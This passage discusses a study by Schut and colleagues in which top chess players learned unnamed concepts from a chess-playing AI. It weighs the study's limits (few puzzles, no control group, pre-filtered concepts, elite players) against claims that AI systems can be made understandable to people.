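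The experiment was small, with about a dozen puzzles per player in each test, so the smallest gain was one extra correct answer. It also had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the final set. Still, it suggests that experts can learn at least some machine concepts that have no name.

The chess study by Schut and colleagues gives less support to explanatory optimism, because they had already discarded concepts that a weaker program couldn't learn, and those might have included the ones most alien to people. The players they taught were also among the best in the world, and most people who need to understand an AI system won't have comparable expertise in what it does.
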